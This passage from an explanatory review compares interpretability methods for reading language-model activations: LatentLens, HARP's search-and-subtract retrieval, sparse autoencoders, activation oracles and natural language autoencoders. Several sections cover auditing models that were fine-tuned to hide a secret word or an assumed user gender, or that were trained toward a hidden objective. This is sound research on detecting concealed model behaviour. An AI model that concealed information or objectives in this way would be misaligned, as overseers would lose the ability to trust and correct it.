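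Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. They suggest that the vision encoder and connector have already done some of the processing that a language model does on text in its first layers, such as combining a word with its context. As evidence, they compared each activation with the input vector at the same position. The average cosine similarity often fell below 0.4 by layer 4 for text but often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers for image tokens, so the language model seemed to have less processing left to do on the image tokens.

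Vector length may be another reason for this stability. Image tokens were longer than text activations in all nine trained models, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, so the size of what it adds doesn't grow with the length of the stream. If a block adds a perpendicular vector of length 10 to a text activation of length 10, the cosine between the old and new activations is 0.71. If it adds the same vector to an image token of length 1,000, the cosine is 0.99995. Image tokens may therefore keep their direction simply because they are long. This could explain why they continue to resemble the middle layers, but not why they already do so at the input.

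To check whether rogue dimensions were creating false matches, Krojer and colleagues took the longest image token from each of the nine models and plotted its coordinates. The values formed roughly a bell curve with no extreme outliers, so these tokens were long because all their coordinates were large.

This is fairly strong evidence for the nine tokens they examined. A single coordinate can produce a high cosine only if it is large in both vectors. If a stored text activation consisted almost entirely of one massive coordinate, its cosine with such an image token would typically be about 1/√4096, or 0.016. But the check covers only one token per model and can't detect a shared direction spread over thousands of coordinates. It would be more direct to split the cosines of actual matches by coordinate, and to subtract the average image token and the average text activation before the search.

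### Does the model use what the lookup finds?

An image token could resemble " clocks" without the model using that resemblance to write its caption. In their discussion of the reviews of LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues say they don't know whether the matches influence the model's behaviour. They had tried setting about 30% of the image tokens to zero, choosing either the more or the less interpretable ones, to see which mattered more for captions. Some language models behaved strangely, and the researchers considered the results too preliminary to publish.

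Their captioning scores also give a reason for caution. GPT-4o rated the captions from each model on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Vision encoder with Llama 3 8B | Interpretable with LatentLens | Caption score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 77.4% | 4.46 |
| SigLIP | 62.3% | 6.95 |

The model with more interpretable image tokens wrote much worse captions, so a higher share of readable matches doesn't mean that the language model gets more useful information from the image. DINOv2's vectors may be harder to use for captions because it learned from images without any text.

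Krojer and colleagues propose a more direct test: push an image token towards different neighbours and see whether the caption changes accordingly. If moving a token from near " clocks" towards " windows" made the model describe windows, the match would reflect something the model uses to write the caption. The test would need a random change of the same size as a control, because any large enough change can disrupt a caption.

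### Speech with a known answer

Speech allows a stricter test than images because each stretch of sound corresponds to a known word, whereas people can disagree about which words fit an image patch. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, adapted LatentLens to language models that process both speech and text. They averaged each word's text activations at each layer, giving one reference vector per word instead of one per context. They then checked whether the spoken word was among the ten closest to the speech activation at any layer and any position within the word.

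For their main model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, the shares of words recovered were:

| Method | Short synthetic prompts | Natural speech |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup among averaged text activations | 68.1% | 40.3% |
| Logit lens | 61.9% | 71.7% |
| Trained linear probe | 87.7% | 89.4% |

Other words of similar frequency appeared in the lookup's top ten only 14.8% of the time for the synthetic prompts and 6.3% for natural speech. The matches therefore reflect the spoken word, not just how common a word is. But the lookup's advantage over the logit lens disappeared on natural speech. In a model based on Qwen2.5 3B, the lookup stayed slightly ahead on natural speech, with 43.6% against 40.8%.

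The probes show that the activations contained information about many words that the lookup missed, so an unreadable result is weak evidence that the information is absent. Averaging removes the context that distinguishes LatentLens from a lookup among fixed word vectors, so these results don't show how well a lookup among activations from individual contexts would work. Neither Krojer and colleagues nor Sternberg and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information.

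### Gaps in the corpus

A lookup can return only what its corpus contains. About half of the matches in LatentLens are nouns, which may reflect the captions in Visual Genome as much as the image tokens. Krojer and colleagues expect poorer results for subjects that these captions rarely cover, such as specialised scientific images.

The same problem arises with activations from ordinary text. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) gave an AI agent access to 26 million stored text activations. They found that none of the stored activations closest to one from a congressional bill captured the bill's subject. Adding a small set of other legal documents fixed this.

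Searching more text doesn't always make the lookup more informative. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) searched a corpus for the closest matches to directions that small trained add-ons write into a language model. Each direction has a known theme, so one can check whether the retrieved passages name it. Enlarging the corpus from 625,000 passages to 10 million raised the highest cosine from 0.081 to 0.088, but the share of top passages that named the theme went from 4% to 2%, a difference within the noise. The ranking uses only cosine, so a closer passage can displace one that happened to name the theme.

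These cosines are also barely above the 0.065 that the same search found for random directions. Some directions that a model can write may have no close counterpart in ordinary text. If so, a larger corpus would mostly add near-random matches. Storage is another obstacle. Keeping the activations for all 320 million positions in that search, with 5,120 coordinates each, would take 3.3 terabytes for one layer of one model.

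## Repeated retrieval compared with trained interpretability methods

An activation usually represents several things at once, and a single lookup tends to find only the strongest. For example, the activation for a bill that gives tax relief to fishing boats might give fishing twice as much weight as tax. If the database contains many passages about fishing, they can fill all ten places in the neighbour list and leave no room for tax, and a longer list may only add more passages about fishing.

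LatentLens and the vocabulary lenses search only once. In HARP, which Balasubramanian and Feizi presented in July 2026, an AI agent names the theme of the first matches, subtracts that theme from the activation and searches again. They also use HARP to ask whether methods that need training, such as sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, find anything that a search through stored text would miss.

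### Search, subtract, search again

The agent is GPT-4o-mini, and it never sees the text that produced the activation. To find the main concepts in an activation a, it works through a loop:

1. Search the database for the ten or so stored activations closest to a.
2. Look for a theme in the passages they come from, such as fishing.
3. Build a direction for the theme from a difference of means, u = (v̄₊ − v̄₋) / |v̄₊ − v̄₋|. Here v̄₊ is the average of the vectors that match the theme, and v̄₋ is the average of some that don't.
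4. Subtract the part of the activation that lies along this direction: a′ = a − (a·u) u.
5. Search again with a′. If the theme has gone, keep the concept and look for the next one.

If the theme remains, the agent can choose other vectors in step 3, or subtract three to five principal components of the matching vectors instead of one direction. Once it has several concepts, it subtracts them all at once from the original activation, in the combination that leaves the shortest remainder.

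The agent can also use the zero vector as v̄₋, so that u points along the average of the matches. This is simpler, but it can remove too much. In the following example, the first coordinate stands for fishing, the second for tax and the third for something unrelated. The activation is a = (4, 2, 1). The fishing passages come mostly from regulations that also mention fees, so their average is (3, 1, 0).

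With the zero vector, u is (3, 1, 0)/√10. The agent subtracts 1.4 × (3, 1, 0), which leaves (−0.2, 0.6, 1). If it instead uses passages that mention fees but not fishing, with an average of (0, 1, 0), the difference is (3, 0, 0), so u is (1, 0, 0) and the remainder is (0, 2, 1). The table shows the cosine of each query with the average fishing passage, a tax passage at (0, 3, 0) and an unrelated passage at (0, 0, 3).

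| Query | Fishing | Tax | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| After subtraction, with the zero vector | 0 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| After subtraction, with passages about fees | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Using the zero vector as the comparison removes most of the tax component along with the fishing component. The next search then returns the unrelated passage first, whereas with the better comparison it returns the tax passage.

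The check in step 5 is weaker than it looks, because the old matches tend to drop out of the next search whether or not the agent described them correctly. This happens because subtracting the average of any set of vectors leaves a remainder at right angles to that average, which is why the table shows 0. In the main test, the agent also had to return exactly five concepts and was told to accept a doubtful one rather than return fewer. Running HARP on random vectors would show how many plausible concepts it names when there are none to find.

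### The database and its filters

Balasubramanian and Feizi ran Gemma 2 9B on about 3,900 documents from The Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. They stored the residual stream at every position, mostly around layer 32 of 42. This gave 26 million activations per layer, each labelled with a short excerpt that marks its token.

Without filters, the nearest neighbours are mostly generic. HARP subtracts the corpus average from every activation and removes the ten largest principal components from each query. The agent can also exclude matches at punctuation marks, digits, articles, "and" and common pronouns. The database applies this filter before picking the closest matches, so excluded tokens don't take up places in the list.

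The search ranks stored vectors by dot product, which Balasubramanian and Feizi treat as equivalent to cosine similarity because the vectors have roughly equal lengths. But lengths in the residual stream can vary a lot, and an unusually long stored vector will appear in more nearest-neighbour lists than it would under cosine similarity.

### Two kinds of trained reader

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. The one that Balasubramanian and Feizi used for most tests has about 131,000 features, and its developers trained it on roughly a billion activations. A language model labelled each feature after seeing the tokens that activate it most. To turn the active features into an answer, Balasubramanian and Feizi scored each one by c × log(1/f), where c is its strength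 and f is the fraction of all tokens on which it is active. A feature with strength 3 that is active on 0.1% of tokens scores 20.7, while one with strength 5 that is active on 10% scores 11.5. A small language model read the labels of the top-scoring features and gave the answer.

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt and add the activation v to the residual stream h at that position, after the second layer:

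h′ = h + |h| v/|v|.

The rescaling gives every inserted activation the same length as the vector already there. The oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after the activation.

Balasubramanian and Feizi say that both methods take much more compute to set up than HARP. This is clearly true of the autoencoder. The oracle takes less than that suggests, since Karvonen and colleagues needed only 10 GPU-hours to train one for an 8-billion-parameter model. HARP also uses more compute per question, because each question requires several calls to a language model.

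### Finding the main concepts of a passage

The first comparison used 200 summaries of US Congressional bills and 200 Wikipedia passages. Each method produced five concepts from the average activation of a passage. A language model judged how important each concept was to the passage and how much of the passage the five covered together. It scored the concepts once against the passage itself and once against concepts written by people.

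HARP came first on both measures, for both collections and under both ways of scoring. Its coverage was up to 1.9 times that of the autoencoder and 1.6 times that of the oracle. About the oracle's later concepts, 24% for the bills and 31% for Wikipedia were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with less than about 10% for the other two methods. Repeated subtraction should help most with this problem, because it stops the agent from finding the same theme again.

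HARP's result for the bills comes from the database with the extra legal documents. Balasubramanian and Feizi present the ability to add documents as an advantage, since extending an autoencoder or oracle would require retraining it. But adding them also meant that HARP was adapted to legal text while the other two methods weren't. Someone studying an unfamiliar activation might not notice that the database lacks documents on its subject. This objection applies less to HARP's lead on Wikipedia, because the original database already included other Wikipedia articles.

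All the scores in this test measure agreement with what the passage says. A person could do very well by reading the passage, so the test can't show whether any method finds something in an activation that isn't obvious from the text.

### Detection, steering and hidden information

The remaining tests have more definite answers. AUC is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it.

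| Test | HARP | Oracle | Autoencoder | Did HARP search its database? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 | No |
| Detecting a concept, hard cases only (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 | No |
| Steering (0 to 2) | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.02 | Probably not |
| Naming a hidden word | 73% | 80% | 51% | Yes, once |
| Inferring the user's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% | No |

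The **detection** task used ten concepts, such as references to JSON objects in code, from the public benchmark AxBench. The hard cases were texts on a related topic that didn't contain the concept. HARP's agent wrote 25 pairs of sentences that differed only in the concept, and used the difference between the two sets' mean activations as the concept's direction. The result is good for a simple linear probe, but the method doesn't involve retrieval.

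The inputs also favoured HARP over the oracle. HARP and the autoencoder scored every token of a text and kept the highest score, while the oracle received a single average over the text. A concept that appears at one token in a hundred makes up only a hundredth of the average, but it can still produce the highest score. Each concept also had only two to eight hard cases, so for some concepts a single text could determine half of the score.

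The autoencoder's poor result is less surprising. Autoencoders had already done worse than simple baselines on AxBench, as the commentary *Methodological disaster zone* points out.

**Steering** means adding a concept's direction to the activations while the model writes, to make the text express the concept. A language model rated the results from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. HARP scored 0.20, which is ten times the autoencoder's score but still low out of 2. On the concept alone, HARP scored 0.78 and the autoencoder 0.42. At high strengths, HARP's directions increasingly reduced the text's fluency and the model's ability to follow instructions.

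The **hidden words** test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a word, such as "moon" or "salt", without saying it. For each of ten prompts like "Hint me", HARP ran one search with a single activation from the start of the model's turn, and the agent guessed the word from the ten passages the search returned. Closely related guesses, such as "music" for "song", also counted as correct.

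Balasubramanian and Feizi claim in their abstract that HARP outperforms both trained methods on secret elicitation, which covers hidden words and gender. However, the oracle did better on hidden words and slightly better on the average of the two tests. With 200 prompts for hidden words and about 400 for gender, both gaps are less than two standard errors, assuming the prompts are independent.

The set-up can matter more than the method. Karvonen and colleagues reported that their oracle was only 21% accurate on these hidden-word models, but they used a different set of prompts and gave the oracle activations from the whole prompt. They found that a single activation can work better on this task.

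The **user gender** task uses models fine-tuned to assume that the user is male or female without saying so. HARP subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at words like "I" and "my", then compared the difference with a female-minus-male direction built from sentence pairs. The oracle received activations from all of the user's tokens. The oracle did better on direct questions about the user, while HARP did better on general questions.

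### Concepts without a direction

Every tool in HARP's loop is linear, which makes some concepts hard to find. Suppose two coordinates show whether each of two characters in a story is lying (1) or telling the truth (−1), and the concept is "exactly one of them is lying". The matching activations are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the others are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction to subtract. The principal components of the matching vectors would reveal the line through (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but the agent would first need both kinds of match. The two kinds point in opposite directions, so a search with one ranks the other last. HARP would probably find only the concept "this particular character is lying", unless the model also stored "exactly one of them is lying" along its own direction.

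Balasubramanian and Feizi acknowledge this limit and add that HARP can't follow a computation across several layers. A curved representation is a less extreme case. The curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku needs six dimensions, slightly more than the three to five that HARP normally subtracts. The agent might remove most of the curve, but it would first have to notice that the retrieved passages all stop at the same point in a line.

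An autoencoder's features are also directions, so it has a similar problem. An oracle doesn't have this restriction, because it processes the activation with a whole language model. None of HARP's tests includes a concept chosen to reveal this difference.

### Is a trained reader a compressed database?

Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that autoencoders and oracles act as lossy databases that compress many pairs of activations and texts into a set of features or a fine-tuned model. HARP keeps the pairs and searches them directly. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that trained methods don't yet extract insights beyond their training data.

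The best evidence that the oracle succeeds largely through retrieval is the hidden-word test, where one search achieved most of the oracle's score. This is presented as direct evidence, but two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. A more informative test would be to train the oracle without any texts about the moon and see whether it could still name "moon". HARP didn't search its database for the detection and gender results, so they don't help answer this question.

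The comparison also used existing autoencoders and oracles, which were trained on different data from that in HARP's database. A proper test of the thesis would give retrieval and training the same examples. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, where they trained models to describe autoencoder features from Llama-3.1-8B. As a baseline, they found the most similar feature in the training set and repeated its description.

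| Vectors to describe | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Trained Qwen3-8B | Nearest training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 76.2 | 70.3 | 58.5 |
| Whole activations | 49.7 | 21.1 | 38.9 |
| Differences between activations | 32.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 |

The first row shows how well the descriptions matched existing labels, out of 100. The other two rows show how well a second model could use a description to predict which tokens align with the vector, expressed as a correlation multiplied by 100.

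The trained Llama beat the lookup in every row, so it had learned to do more than repeat the closest example. With only 0.8% of the training features, it scored about 54 on new features, which is 71% of its final score and not far below the lookup's score with all the training features. This counts against the strong form of the database thesis. But the trained Qwen did worse than the lookup on whole activations and on differences, which suggests that much of Llama's advantage comes from having produced the activations itself. The lookup was also much simpler than HARP, with one neighbour, no agent and no subtraction, so HARP might close some of the gap.

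### Recovering nearby text

A trained reader, such as an activation oracle, can also seem to interpret an activation when it has only inferred the words around it. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) calls this text inversion. About 600,000 of the oracle's million training examples ask for nearby words, so it is heavily trained to do this.

To test for it, they gave a model either a complete problem or one with a missing fact, such as a question about a swimming pool that left out the pool's dimensions. They then inserted the same words into the model's reasoning in both cases and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same classification for 53 of 54 passages and never identified the missing fact. In a separate test on politically sensitive questions, the oracle answered as well or better without an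 activation, because it had already learned the answers.

This fits the idea that oracles mostly retrieve text, but HARP has the same weakness. Its labels are passages of text, and the closest activation often comes from the same token in a similar sentence. Hidden words are a better test for both methods, since they appear in neither the prompt nor the reply.

### Newer oracles and language autoencoders

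HARP's comparison used the original 2025 oracle. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data, inserted activations from five layers and increased their strength. The oracle's score on a new set of tests, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They describe the gain in capability as marginal, but the answers became less vague.

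They also found that the original oracle can look weak if it receives too few activations. When asked why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Repeated sampling helps identify unreliable answers. On questions about hidden words, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time, while answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on were right 94.3% of the time. Only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement.

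In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation h in words z, and another, AR, to turn the description back into an activation. They first train both models on summaries of text, because otherwise the descriptions come out as nonsense. The main training phase then aims to minimise the average of |h − AR(z)|², which requires no questions or labelled answers.

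One test relevant to the database thesis used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in AI training. The describing model was trained on ordinary text that never mentioned the study, yet its descriptions sometimes named it. A search through ordinary text couldn't return that name. But the describing model started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights also held information about the study. Giving it activations from an unmodified Haiku 3.5 would help to show whether the name came from the activations or from the describing model's weights.

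The same work supports the thesis for sparse autoencoders. In earlier research, AI agents using a sparse autoencoder could uncover this model's hidden objective only if the autoencoder's training data included the documents about the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that such autoencoders may be a complicated form of semantic search.

Natural language autoencoders produce descriptions that contain many false claims about the text, though the general theme is usually right. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, not counting the first phase, and each description takes about 500 tokens to write.

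Later studies have tried natural language autoencoders on hidden words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them without retraining to 12 fine-tuned models, and the descriptions named the hidden word at 14% to 27% of positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations and recovered the word for most models. These results aren't comparable with HARP's 73%, which is a share of prompts rather than of positions or models.

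Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better. Chalnev took the high retrieval score mainly as confirmation that the system's two models could pass information to each other, which they can do even if the descriptions aren't good explanations.
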